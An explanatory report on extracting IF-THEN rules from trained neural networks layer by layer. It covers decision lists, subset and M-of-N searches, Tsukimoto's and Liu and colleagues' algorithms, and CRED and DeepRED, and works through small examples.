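# Extracting logical rules from a neural network layer by layer, and pruning them

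## What layer-by-layer rule extraction is

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into IF-THEN rules that a person can read. A network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and it is hard to tell from the weights alone why two inputs get different answers. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) adopts Craven's definition of the task, which calls for a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Layer-by-layer extraction builds this description by writing a logical expression for each neuron in terms of the neurons that feed it, then combining these expressions until a single one gives the output in terms of the inputs. The combined expression can become enormous, so most methods also prune.

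El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and date the first method to 1988. They found a burst of papers in the 1990s, then a decline, and new interest in recent years. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) analysed 132 methods in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, including methods for other kinds of opaque model.

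### Networks of threshold neurons

A feedforward network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The input layer holds the features of a case, the output layer gives the answer, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. Values travel only from input to output. Each neuron takes the values from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies an activation function to the sum.

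Papers variously draw a network's inputs at the bottom, left or top, and their words for direction depend on the drawing. For example, *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) processes the hidden layers in "descending order", meaning from the output back towards the inputs. In this report, the layer *below* a neuron is the adjacent layer nearer the inputs, however the network is drawn, and *downstream* means nearer the output.

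The simplest activation function gives a threshold neuron. With inputs x1 to xn, weights w1 to wn and a threshold θ, it outputs 1 when w1x1 + … + wnxn ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron can act as a logic gate when its inputs are each 0 or 1. The test x1 + x2 ≥ 2 is AND, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 is OR, and −x1 ≥ 0 is NOT. A neuron with the test 2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 outputs 1 when x1 is 1 or when x2 and x3 are both 1.

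Suppose that every input to the network is 0 or 1 and every neuron is a threshold neuron. Each layer then receives and outputs only 0s and 1s. With n inputs, the network computes a Boolean function, which can be written as a table with 2ⁿ rows and an output of 0 or 1 in each. You can always build a formula for this function by writing one AND for each row whose output is 1 and joining them all with OR, but the formula may be long. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, notes that Boolean circuits also translate efficiently into threshold networks with weights and biases of −1, 0 and 1, and back again.

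Few networks in use are this simple. According to *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022), the older layer-by-layer methods assumed that hidden neurons had a sigmoid activation, an S-shaped curve that the methods treated as roughly binary. The most popular activation today is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Numerical features must also be divided into ranges, and each categorical feature must be replaced with one binary input per value. When a method rounds a sigmoid to 0 or 1, its formula describes the rounded network, which may differ from the original on some inputs.

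### Rules, premises and decision lists

A condition is a single test, such as x1 = 1 or h2 > 0.5, where h2 is the value of a hidden neuron. A rule has the form IF premise THEN answer, where the premise is a conjunction of conditions, all of which must hold. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean AND, OR and NOT, and x1 on its own is short for x1 = 1. This report uses "condition" and "premise" instead of "term" because "term" has two senses in the papers. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, uses it for a whole conjunction, and Zilke and colleagues use it for a single test.

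An OR of such premises is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). It is equivalent to an unordered set of rules for one class, in which each conjunction is the premise of a rule with answer 1, and an input that satisfies none of them gets 0. One can check each rule without looking at the others, because in Wurm's definition a rule applies to a network if its conclusion is true of the output for every input that satisfies its premise.

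Decision lists, which Rivest introduced, are ordered. A decision list is a sequence of tests, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and the first test that holds decides. A default at the end catches whatever is left. Rivest suggests reading such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early. Take this one:

- if x1, answer 1
- otherwise, if ¬x2, answer 0
- otherwise, if x3, answer 1
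- otherwise, answer 0

Its three variables give eight possible inputs, and the list sorts them as follows.

| Inputs | Number of cases | Entry that decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 4 | first | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 2 | second | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | 1 | third | 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | 1 | default | 0 |

The answers match those of the neuron 2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. But the third entry would be false as a rule on its own, because when x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, the condition x3 holds and the answer is 0. A decision list with a default avoids two problems that can occur in an unordered set with rules for both classes. In such a set, an input may match no rule, or it may match two rules that disagree. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) counts both cases as errors.

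### From a decision list to a formula

To combine the descriptions of several neurons, an extractor needs each description as a formula that it can insert into another. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives the general conversion from a decision list to a formula. An entry determines the list's output exactly when its own test holds and every earlier test fails. The list therefore outputs 1 when these conditions hold for at least one entry whose output is 1. For the example above, the conversion gives x1 ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3).

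The ¬x1 in that formula does no work, and a shorter recipe leaves it out:

> For each test answered 1, AND it with the negation of every earlier test answered 0. Then OR the results together.

The short formula agrees with the list on every input, even though it doesn't negate earlier tests answered 1. Suppose that a test answered 1 holds and no earlier test answered 0 does. The first test to hold is then either this one or an earlier one also answered 1, so the list outputs 1. Conversely, if the list outputs 1, the deciding test is answered 1 and nothing before it holds, so its part of the formula is true.

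In the example, the tests answered 1 are x1 and x3. Nothing comes before x1, so it stands alone. One test answered 0 comes before x3, namely ¬x2, and its negation is x2, which gives x2 ∧ x3. The default of 0 adds nothing. The result is

> x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3)

with three conditions where the general conversion had four.

Two variations are common. If the default is 1, the extractor treats it as a final test that always holds, so it contributes the negations of all the tests answered 0. If a downstream neuron depends on this neuron being 0, the extractor also needs a formula for the answer 0. Rivest observes that swapping all the 0s and 1s among the answers produces the list for the opposite function. Here the swapped list gives (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ ¬x3), which is true exactly when x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3) is false.

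The recipe produces DNF directly when every test is a single condition. If a test is a conjunction such as a ∧ b, its negation is ¬a ∨ ¬b, and multiplying out such ORs to get DNF makes the formula longer.

### The procedure in four steps

Lal and Mithal illustrate extraction with a toy network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. It has five binary inputs (red, yellow, small, medium and big). For any tomato, exactly one colour input and one size input are 1. Two hidden ReLU neurons, n1 and n2, feed an output neuron that predicts "ripe" when n1 + n2 ≥ 1.

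The first step is to describe each neuron in terms of the layer below it. The value of n1 is ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5). For a red tomato that is medium or big, the sum is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1. A red small tomato gives 0, and every yellow one gives a negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0. So n1 is 1 for tomatoes that are red and either medium or big, and 0 for all others. The weights of n2 are different (3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, again with 5 subtracted), but it has the same value as n1 for all six possible tomatoes. Both neurons output only 0 or 1 in this example, so Boolean logic is enough to describe them, and the output neuron is n1 ∨ n2.

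The second step is to determine what the downstream layers use. In this network, the output depends only on whether at least one hidden neuron is 1. The two hidden neurons always have the same value, so describing one of them is enough. In larger networks, this step can let the extractor skip neurons that appear in no downstream expression.

The next step is to simplify the rules. Substituting the descriptions of n1 and n2 into n1 ∨ n2 produces the same expression twice, so one copy can be removed. Any premise that no tomato could satisfy, such as red ∧ yellow, can also be removed, and a neuron whose value never changes can be replaced with a constant.

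The last step is to read the expression at the output: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big. Lal and Mithal arrive at these two rules, with "not ripe" as the default.

Methods differ in the direction they take through the layers. Lal and Mithal's own algorithm runs forward from the inputs. Fu's KT, an early method they describe, starts at the output and searches backward one layer at a time. Zilke and colleagues also go backward when they extract rules. Going backward helps with the second step because the conditions that downstream rules place on a layer are already known when the extractor reaches it.

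### Looking inside the network, or only at its answers

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gives the standard classification of these methods. It sorts them along five dimensions, of which the most relevant here is translucency, the degree to which a method examines the inside of the network. *Decompositional* extraction derives rules from individual neurons or layers and then combines them. *Pedagogical* extraction learns rules only from the network's inputs and outputs. *Eclectic* extraction is a hybrid of the two.

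Pedagogical extraction uses ordinary machine learning to learn rules from the network's outputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits Craven and Shavlik with introducing the approach in 1994. In the version that Zilke and colleagues use as a baseline, the network classifies the training examples, and C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, fits a tree to those classifications instead of the true labels. Such a method works the same way for any number of hidden layers, and also for models that aren't neural networks. Hailesilassie considers the pedagogical approach better on computing time and flexibility, and calls the decompositional approach potentially "tedious".

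In return, decompositional extraction explains the network's parts. Rules learned only from a network's inputs and outputs may predict the output well but still fail to reflect the function of each neuron, as *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) points out. In the tomato network, a pedagogical method could find the same two rules but would not reveal that n1 and n2 are duplicates.

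The boundary between these categories is blurry. Zilke and colleagues classify FERNN, a method for networks with one hidden layer, as eclectic, while both Hailesilassie and Lal and Mithal list it as decompositional. DeepRED is decompositional in that it describes the network layer by layer, but it obtains each layer's rules by fitting decision trees to recorded activations, which is pedagogical extraction applied to one layer at a time. Lal and Mithal repeat a claim from earlier work that decompositional methods have higher fidelity and poorer comprehensibility. This is plausible for methods that compute their rules from the weights, but a method that learns them from examples can make errors at every layer.

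### Fidelity, accuracy and rule complexity

*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. *Accuracy* is the share on which they give the true label, whatever the network's answer. Fidelity measures how well the rules imitate the network, and accuracy measures how well they classify the inputs.

The accuracy of extracted rules can differ from their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly, with two possible classes, and the rules agree with it on 95. If the network got the other five cases wrong, the rules are right on 95 cases, five more than the network. If it got those five right, the rules are right on only 85. Rules can also be as accurate as the network without agreeing with it on every case. If they are right on 90 cases but wrong on a different ten, they contradict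 the network on 20. Rules with perfect fidelity reproduce all of the network's mistakes, which is what someone auditing the network wants.

In a two-class problem, wherever the network is wrong, a rule can match the network or the truth but not both. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and proposed choosing the measure according to the goal. Someone who uses the network to find good rules about the world should judge the rules by accuracy. Someone who wants to understand the network should judge them by fidelity, and for that purpose rules that gain accuracy by disagreeing with the network are worse.

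A fidelity figure also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Wurm remarks that the literature often uses "fidelity" for agreement with the training data instead of agreement with the network. Even when it is measured against the network, 100% fidelity on a test set doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs. Wurm proved that checking a rule against every possible input is co-NP-complete for both Boolean and ReLU networks, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Most published figures are therefore estimates from a sample.

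*Rule complexity* is the size of the extracted expression. Some papers count rules, some count conditions, and some report the average length of a premise. The formula x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3) has two rules, three conditions and an average premise length of 1.5. These measures approximate how hard the rules are to read, and they depend heavily on the notation. Liu and colleagues give the example of a neuron with five inputs that outputs 1 when 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.4x3 + 0.4x4 + 0.4x5 ≥ 0.8. Any two inputs reach the threshold but no single input does, so "at least two of the five" describes the neuron completely. In DNF the same function takes ten rules and twenty conditions, so comparing sizes is informative only between rules written in the same form.

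## Turning a single neuron's weights into a decision list

An extractor can describe a threshold neuron without any data by working out from its weights which combinations of inputs bring the weighted sum up to the threshold. A truth table would list them all, but for a neuron with 20 inputs it has over a million rows. The methods below avoid the full table where they can, and differ in which neurons they describe exactly and how they approximate the rest.

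### Searching for inputs that force a neuron on

Fu (1991) introduced the KT algorithm in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT searches for confirming rules, which give conditions under which the neuron must output 1, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions under which it must output 0. In a thesis on rule extraction, Zilke describes the search as a tree in which each node is a premise and each of its children adds one more input to that premise. Three heuristics stop a branch from growing when further conditions cannot improve it.

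Each input can appear in a premise as x, as ¬x or not at all, which gives 3ⁿ possible premises for n inputs. KT uses the signs of the weights to reduce this number. An input with a positive weight can only help to turn the neuron on, so a confirming rule never needs its negation, and an input with a negative weight appears only in negated form. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes that this leaves 2ⁿ premises. For 20 inputs, that is about a million instead of 3.5 billion.

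Liu and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active when 3x1 − 5x2 + 6x3 ≥ 5. KT first searches for sets of inputs with positive weights that reach the threshold, and x3 is enough because its weight is 6. It then checks the inputs with negative weights. If x2 is also 1, the sum drops to 1, so the rule becomes x3 ∧ ¬x2. Adding x1 doesn't help, since 3 − 5 + 6 = 4 is still below 5. The neuron is therefore equivalent to x3 ∧ ¬x2, and x1 has no effect on its output despite a weight of 3.

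Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call searches of this kind subset algorithms. The simplest version tries each input alone, then every pair, and so on, then deletes any rule that a shorter one already covers. The computation grows with the number of subsets of the inputs, so every implementation limits the search. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output neurons.

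### M-of-N rules

Many of those rules are repetitive. Suppose a neuron gives B, C and D the same positive weight, gives E the opposite weight, and turns on when at least three of the conditions B, C, D and ¬E hold. A subset search returns four rules, one for each choice of three conditions. Towell and Shavlik noticed this pattern in the output of SUBSET, their subset algorithm, and designed a method that looks directly for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". AND is the case M = N and OR is the case M = 1. Researchers have since used the same form for convolutional networks.

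The method has six steps:

1. Group the neuron's incoming weights into clusters of similar size.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its cluster.
3. Delete clusters that do not affect whether the neuron turns on.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain only the thresholds.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Where possible, rewrite that rule without weights.

In one example, a neuron has seven inputs, grouped into a cluster of three with weight 6.1 each and a cluster of four with weight 1.1 each. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold. Two heavy inputs alone add up to 12.2, which is above it. The light inputs can never change the output, so the method deletes them, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

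The last step is harder when two clusters matter. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a neuron that turns on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This becomes three rules: at least two of the first group, at least one of the first group and two of the second, or all of X, Y and Z. If a neuron would need more than five rules, the method leaves it as a weighted inequality.

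The amount of computation grows approximately with the cube of the number of inputs per neuron, while for SUBSET it grows exponentially. This reduction in computation sacrifices exactness, because the rules describe the network as altered by steps 2 to 4, not the original. Part of step 3 also uses the training examples, deleting any cluster that is not needed to classify any of them.

Towell and Shavlik measured the effect on two problems in DNA analysis. They encoded textbook rules in their networks' initial weights, then trained the networks.

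| | Agreement with network, splice junctions | Agreement with network, promoters | Rules extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 364 and 322 |
| M-of-N | 93% | 99% | far fewer |

These figures measure fidelity on the training examples. Fidelity was much lower on the examples the network got wrong than on those it classified correctly. On the wrong ones, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. Towell and Shavlik think the method removes some of the network's overfitting, which helps accuracy but keeps an auditor from seeing the network's mistakes.

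The M-of-N method also doesn't always produce simple M-of-N rules. For promoters, it extracted nine rules from a network of 3,000 links, and five of them remained weighted inequalities. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, objected that such rules may be hard for people to interpret. Their algorithm instead finds the template closest to a neuron's actual weights and returns the corresponding rule. The template for "M of N" has N weights of equal size, zeros for all the others, and a matching threshold.

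A neuron with 20 inputs has over 46 billion possible M-of-N rules, but Alexander and Mozer showed that only 110 templates need checking if the inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The closest template may still compute a different function from the neuron. On the promoter task, they obtained a single "5 of" rule that classified 87.6% of test cases correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network.

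### Tsukimoto's method

Tsukimoto's *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (1997) instead finds the Boolean function nearest to each neuron. A sigmoid neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each input, and the nearest Boolean function rounds that number at 0.5. Computing this function input by input takes exponential time, so Tsukimoto builds it from conjunctions, beginning with the shortest.

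A conjunction belongs in the formula if the neuron's value is at least 0.5 on every input that satisfies it. It is enough to check the satisfying input with the lowest sum, where each variable outside the conjunction is 0 if its weight is positive and 1 if its weight is negative. If that sum reaches the threshold, the conjunction passes. For 2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2, the neuron from the previous section, x1 passes because the sum is 2 even when x2 and x3 are 0. Neither x2 nor x3 passes alone, but x2 ∧ x3 does. Joining the conjunctions that pass with OR gives x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3), which is already in DNF.

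Each test takes little computation, so the running time depends on the number of conjunctions. With 20 inputs, and the sign of each condition fixed by its weight, there are 1,350 conjunctions of at most three conditions and over a million of any length. The method takes polynomial time only if the user sets a maximum length. Liu and colleagues point out that this maximum is difficult to choose, because one that is too small may make the method miss the function and one that is too large may make it run too long.

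Tsukimoto also patented a variant, described in *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy*, that tests conjunctions only on training examples. This saves work and fits the formula closely to the data. However, a conjunction can pass even if the neuron outputs 0 on an input that satisfies it, as long as that input is not in the training set.

### Reading the formula off the largest weight

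Liu and colleagues avoid the search when a neuron is a *1-decision list*, a decision list in which every test is a single condition. Biologists call these functions nested canalyzing functions. In them, one variable can determine the output by itself, and if it doesn't, a second variable can, and so on.

The first step is to put the neuron in canonical form, with all weights positive and in descending order. A negative weight is removed by switching to the negated input. Since x2 = 1 − ¬x2, the expression −5x2 is equal to −5 + 5·¬x2. Moving the constant to the other side raises the threshold by 5. The neuron 3x1 − 5x2 + 6x3 ≥ 5 thus becomes

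> 6x3 + 5·¬x2 + 3x1 ≥ 10

after sorting, and it gives the same answer on every input.

The algorithm, ExtractNC, then looks at the largest weight w, which belongs to some condition x. It compares w, and the sum of all the other weights, with the threshold θ:

- If w ≥ θ, then x is enough to turn the neuron on. Write "x OR the rest", where the rest is the neuron without x and with the same threshold.
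- If the other weights add up to less than θ, the neuron cannot turn on without x. Write "x AND the rest", where the rest has threshold θ − w.
- If neither holds, stop and report failure.

It repeats this on the remaining conditions until the output is constant or only one condition is left. The output is always 1 if the threshold is 0 or less, and always 0 if the threshold is greater than the sum of the remaining weights.

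For 2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2, which is already in canonical form, the steps are as follows.

| Remaining test | Comparison | Formula | Entry in the decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 | x1 alone reaches 2 | x1 ∨ (…) | if x1, answer 1 |
| x2 + x3 ≥ 2 | x2 alone gives 1, and so does x3 | x2 ∧ (…) | otherwise, if ¬x2, answer 0 |
| x3 ≥ 1 | only x3 remains | x3 | otherwise, if x3, answer 1; otherwise 0 |

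The formula is x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3), and the right-hand column is the decision list from the previous section. In general, an OR step adds an entry with answer 1, and an AND step adds one with answer 0.

Liu and colleagues prove that ExtractNC can test only the largest weight without wrongly failing. Suppose that the neuron is a 1-decision list whose output is not constant. Then some condition decides the output by itself. If that condition forces a 1, its weight is at least θ, and so is the largest weight. If its absence forces a 0, the remaining weights add up to less than θ, and removing the largest weight instead leaves a sum that is no larger. In both cases, the largest weight passes one of the two tests. ExtractNC therefore never has to go back and try another input, and it finishes in polynomial time.

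### Majorities and splitting

The simplest neuron on which ExtractNC fails is x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. No single input is enough to turn it on, and none is required. The neuron computes "at least 2 of 3", so Liu and colleagues add a second test for such functions, which they call majority functions even when the required number is not a majority. A neuron in canonical form is "at least k of n" exactly when its k smallest weights add up to at least θ and its k − 1 largest weights add up to less than θ. The first condition ensures that any k inputs are enough to turn the neuron on, and the second ensures that k − 1 inputs never are. The extractor tries each k from 2 to n.

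Unlike Towell and Shavlik's clustering, this test doesn't change the weights or require them to be similar. But it considers only votes among all of the neuron's inputs. For example, a neuron with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 is "at least 3 of the first 6", but the test fails because it includes the seventh input, which never changes the output.

When both tests fail, the algorithm splits the neuron on its largest-weight input. If x1 is 1, the other inputs have to reach θ − w1, and if x1 is 0 they have to reach θ. So the neuron is equivalent to

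> (x1 ∧ the rest reaches θ − w1) ∨ (the rest reaches θ)

The second half doesn't need a ¬x1, because x1 has a positive weight and turning it on cannot switch the neuron off. The algorithm then applies both tests to each half and splits again where they fail. Take 5x1 + 3x2 + 3x3 + 2x4 + 2x5 ≥ 10. The largest weight is below 10, the others add up to exactly 10, and no k passes the majority test. Splitting on x1 leaves two smaller neurons over x2 to x5, with thresholds 5 and 10. The second needs all four inputs, so it is x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x5. The first fails both tests again, but after a split on x2 both parts are 1-decision lists. The complete formula is

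> (x1 ∧ ((x2 ∧ (x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5)) ∨ (x3 ∧ (x4 ∨ x5)))) ∨ (x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x5)

The method always gives an exact formula for a single threshold neuron, as it does here. But each split creates two problems that are only one input smaller, so both the running time and the formula can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ. The formula for the seven-input neuron above has 34 conditions, although it is equivalent to "at least 3 of 6". Liu and colleagues suggest also trying a split on the smallest weight and keeping the shorter formula. This takes more time, but it works well here because removing the useless input leaves two neurons that both pass the majority test.

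The nested formulas are often shorter than Tsukimoto's DNF. For 0.5x1 + 0.4x2 + 0.1x3 + 0.1x4 + 0.1x5 + 0.1x6 ≥ 1, Liu and colleagues obtain x1 ∧ x2 ∧ (x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5 ∨ x6), which has six conditions, while Tsukimoto's method gives four conjunctions with twelve conditions in total. Both formulas express the same function, and multiplying out the first produces the second, so a later step that requires DNF removes the saving.

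*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) applies the same pattern of testing a neuron and then splitting it to a logic in which truth values can lie between 0 and 1. It checks whether each neuron corresponds directly to a logical formula, and breaks those that don't into trees of two-input neurons. If no tree reproduces the neuron exactly, it keeps the one with the smallest average error. The result is then an approximation, whereas the method of Liu and colleagues would return a long formula.

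### How many neurons are decision lists

Every 1-decision list is a threshold function, but for neurons with many inputs, very few threshold functions are 1-decision lists. Liu and colleagues show this by counting. Specifying a 1-decision list means ordering the n variables, which can be done in n! ways, and choosing one of five options for each variable x: AND x, AND ¬x, OR x, OR ¬x, or leaving x out. There are therefore at most n!·5ⁿ such functions, while there are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) threshold functions.

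For n = 20, at most about 2 to the power 107.5 functions are 1-decision lists, while at least 2 to the power 190 are threshold functions. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ threshold functions with 20 inputs is therefore a 1-decision list. At n = 10 the two bounds are nearly equal, so they don't show whether 1-decision lists are rare. With three inputs, 96 of the 104 threshold functions are 1-decision lists, and the other eight are "2 of 3" votes in which some inputs may be negated.

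These counts treat every function as equally likely, but training adjusts a neuron's weights to fit data, and the pattern in the data may be simple. Liu and colleagues cite reports that many functions in biology are nested canalyzing. Towell and Shavlik found that training tends to pull the weights in their networks into loose clusters, although those networks had started from rules. Neither paper reports what share of ordinary trained neurons are 1-decision lists, so the counts don't show how often ExtractNC would succeed in practice.

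A designer can also train each neuron to use only k inputs, as in *TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026). When k is small, the extractor can list all 2ᵏ rows of the neuron's truth table and reduce them to a short formula with a standard procedure, whether or not the neuron is a decision list.

### What a cap on conjunction length costs

For neurons that remain complicated, the usual remedy is to limit the number of conditions in a conjunction, as Saito and Nakano and Tsukimoto did. Liu and colleagues use a cap in their experiments too. If they cap 5x1 + 3x2 + 3x3 + 2x4 + 2x5 ≥ 10 at three conditions, the formula loses its last part, x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x5, and becomes

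> x1 ∧ ((x2 ∧ (x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5)) ∨ (x3 ∧ (x4 ∨ x5)))

This differs from the neuron only when x1 = 0 and all the others are 1. The cap therefore introduces an error on one of the 32 possible inputs, and it shortens the formula from twelve conditions to eight.

The same cap can be much more harmful for a neuron that turns on when x1 + … + x9 ≥ 5. Every conjunction that guarantees this has at least five conditions, so a cap of three leaves the formula empty. The empty formula always outputs 0, which is wrong on 256 of the 512 inputs. An M-of-N rule would describe this neuron exactly in one line.

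For a single neuron, the capped formula can output 0 when the neuron outputs 1, but never the reverse, because each remaining conjunction is still sufficient to turn the neuron on. In a network, errors can go in both directions. If a downstream neuron gives this one a negative weight, a missing 1 can wrongly turn the downstream neuron on.

Towell and Shavlik made the more practical objection that a cap that suits one problem may not suit another, and that some problems need long rules. In one of their two DNA problems, the lowest safe cap could have required searching more than 100,000 sets of inputs. In SUBSET, they instead limited the number of rules per neuron.

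### Experiments on trained networks

Liu and colleagues tested their Boolean algorithm on three datasets, with three network architectures for each, working forward from the first layer to the output. The networks had sigmoid neurons, which the algorithm treats as threshold neurons. To keep the rules short, they capped conjunctions at three conditions and, for simplicity, left out the majority test. Networks are harder to analyse than single neurons, and Liu and colleagues proved in the same paper that even deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever outputs 1 is NP-hard.

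The first dataset came from a known rule in a model of the mammalian cell cycle. The protein UbcH10 is active if Cdh1 is absent, or if Ubc is present together with at least one of Cdc20, CycA and CycB. Liu and colleagues generated 16,384 random cases with these five attributes and ten noise attributes. The algorithm recovered the correct rule from all three networks, without any of the noise attributes. This is the clearest of the three results because the right answer was known in advance. It is also a favourable case, since the rule is a 1-decision list and none of its conjunctions needs more than three conditions.

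The second dataset contains the votes of 232 members of the US Congress on 16 issues in 1984, and the task is to identify the Democrats. All three networks gave the same rule, which classifies a member as a Democrat if they voted against the physician fee freeze, or if they voted for the budget resolution, against the anti-satellite test ban and for the synfuels cutback. Tsukimoto had already extracted this rule, which is right for 98.3% of members. The first condition alone is right for 96.9%, so the other three votes correct only about three more records.

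On the third dataset, with 5,644 mushrooms, the rule was that a mushroom is edible if it has no odour or smells of almond or anise, and its spore print is not green. It classifies 99.7% of them correctly. C4.5 learned the odour part directly from the data and classified 98.7% correctly.

These percentages are accuracy, not fidelity, and they were measured on the training data, because Liu and colleagues trained the networks on every complete record. They report no fidelity figures for these rules, but their stopping criterion allows a rough estimate. They stopped training when the loss, a measure of error called binary cross-entropy, fell below 0.02. A wrongly classified case has a loss of at least 0.69, so if 0.02 is the average over the whole dataset, the network was wrong on at most 2.9% of cases. The rules and the network can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so on that assumption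 fidelity was at least 95.4% on the votes and 96.8% on the mushrooms.

When training stops also affects the size of the rules. Liu and colleagues trained one of the mushroom networks further, with mean squared error as the loss. At a loss of 0.0228, the algorithm returned the same short rule even with the cap raised to six conditions, and it did so again at 0.00258. At 0.00086, it returned a rule with more than 20 conditions, although the cap was back at three. Liu and colleagues suspect overfitting and advise choosing the stopping point carefully. That is possible when training a network in order to extract rules from it, but not when explaining a finished network, and the long rule may be the more faithful description of what that network computes.

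## Learning rules for hidden layers from recorded activations

An extractor can also describe a neuron without using its weights. It runs data through the network, records the value of every neuron on every example, and trains a decision tree to predict the values in one layer from those in the layer below. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an answer, and each path through it gives a rule. Because the tree learns from recorded values, the method works with any activation function and with numerical or binary inputs.

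The rules may therefore be wrong on inputs unlike those the tree learned from. An exact formula covers every input, including implausible ones. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) point out in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* that a network's response to implausible inputs may be meaningless, and that rules capturing it can become complicated without classifying real cases any better.

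Researchers also use this method to answer other questions. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, uses the tree to predict from the recorded values whether an image contains a particular feature.

### CRED

Sato and Tsukimoto introduced CRED in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. It uses C4.5 in two rounds. The first tree predicts the network's output from the recorded values of the hidden neurons. In an example that Zilke and colleagues adapt from the original paper, this tree has three paths:

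- if h2 ≤ 0.5, answer class 2
- if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, answer class 1
- if h2 > 0.5 and h1 > 0.6, answer class 2

Only one path leads to class 1, so there is one rule for it, with the premise h2 > 0.5 ∧ h1 ≤ 0.6.

In the second round, CRED expresses each of these two conditions in terms of the inputs. It labels each training example "yes" if its recorded h2 is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. A new tree predicts this label from the number i0 and the category i1, which can be a, b or c. Three paths end in "yes": i0 > 0.5, i0 ≤ 0.5 ∧ i1 = a, and i0 ≤ 0.5 ∧ i1 = b.

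Another tree does the same for h1 ≤ 0.6. In *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke supposes that this tree gives the single rule i0 ≤ 0.4. Class 1 requires both conditions to hold, and i0 cannot be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4, so only two rules remain, with the premises i0 ≤ 0.4 ∧ i1 = a and i0 ≤ 0.4 ∧ i1 = b.

C4.5 chose the thresholds 0.5 and 0.6 by comparing possible cuts in each hidden neuron's recorded values and taking the one that best separates the classes. The downstream tree may cut the same neuron in several places, and each cut is then a separate condition that needs its own tree. If the downstream tree doesn't use a neuron, CRED never describes that neuron.

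CRED also merges similar rules, keeping the looser version of each condition they share and dropping the rest. In an example from González and colleagues, two rules for the same class, with the premises a ≤ 0.3 ∧ b > 4 ∧ c > 2 and a ≤ 0.2 ∧ b > 3 ∧ d > 2, merge into a ≤ 0.3 ∧ b > 3. The merged rule is shorter, but it covers cases that neither original covered, such as a = 0.1, b = 5, c = 0 and d = 0. In preliminary experiments, González and colleagues found this merging too aggressive for networks with several hidden layers.

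### DeepRED's descending pass

DeepRED extends CRED to any number of hidden layers. It handles one class at a time, as follows:

1. Start with the condition that the output neuron for this class is above 0.5.
2. Label each training example according to whether the condition holds.
3. Train a C4.5 tree to predict that label from the recorded values in the layer below.
4. Collect the conditions that appear in the tree's rules, and delete duplicates.
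5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of these conditions, moving down one layer at a time, until the rules test only the network's inputs.

DeepRED then substitutes each layer's rules into those of the next layer.

One of the networks that Zilke and colleagues tested has 784 inputs, hidden layers of ten and five neurons, and two outputs. Suppose the tree for one output splits on the activations of three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer, using one threshold for each. DeepRED then trains three trees on the activations of the ten-neuron layer, one for each threshold, and none for the other two neurons. If the output's tree used two thresholds for one of those three neurons, DeepRED would train four.

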